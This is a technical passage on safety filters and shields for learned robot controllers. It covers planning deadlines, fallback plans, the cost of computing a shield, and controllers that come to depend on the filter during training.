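A predictive filter for a nonlinear system has to solve a difficult planning problem at each step and may not finish in time. If it doesn't, it can follow the rest of its previous plan, which still ends in a safe state if the model is right. Nesti and colleagues treat a late output from the neural network as a fault and switch to the fallback. Pan and colleagues keep slow computations out of the control loop by running the filter 100 times a second, updating the margin 10 times and retraining the network twice. Nearly all the computation for a shield is done beforehand, but it grows quickly. In a simulated junction with two cars, computing the shield took 1.5 seconds without delay and 167 seconds for a delay of a second and a half. If the model changes, engineers have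 to compute the shield again.

A controller trained behind a filter can come to depend on it. On the tiles, the filter reduces a proposed push of either 4 or 10 metres to 1.67 metres. The robot gets the same reward in both cases, so training doesn't teach the controller which pushes are safe. If the filter later fails, the robot crosses the line. Engineers can subtract a penalty from the reward during training whenever the filter changes an action, but they have to choose the size of the penalty. Phan and colleagues also retrain the learned controller while the fallback is in charge, so that it makes fewer unsafe proposals when it regains control. They tried this on a rover in an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas.

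If the controller trains without the filter, the filter's corrections later put the robot in situations that the controller has never practised, as AEGIS did with robot arms. A designer can train with the filter and then test in simulation without it. The crash rate in that test shows how much of the robot's safety depends on the filter alone.
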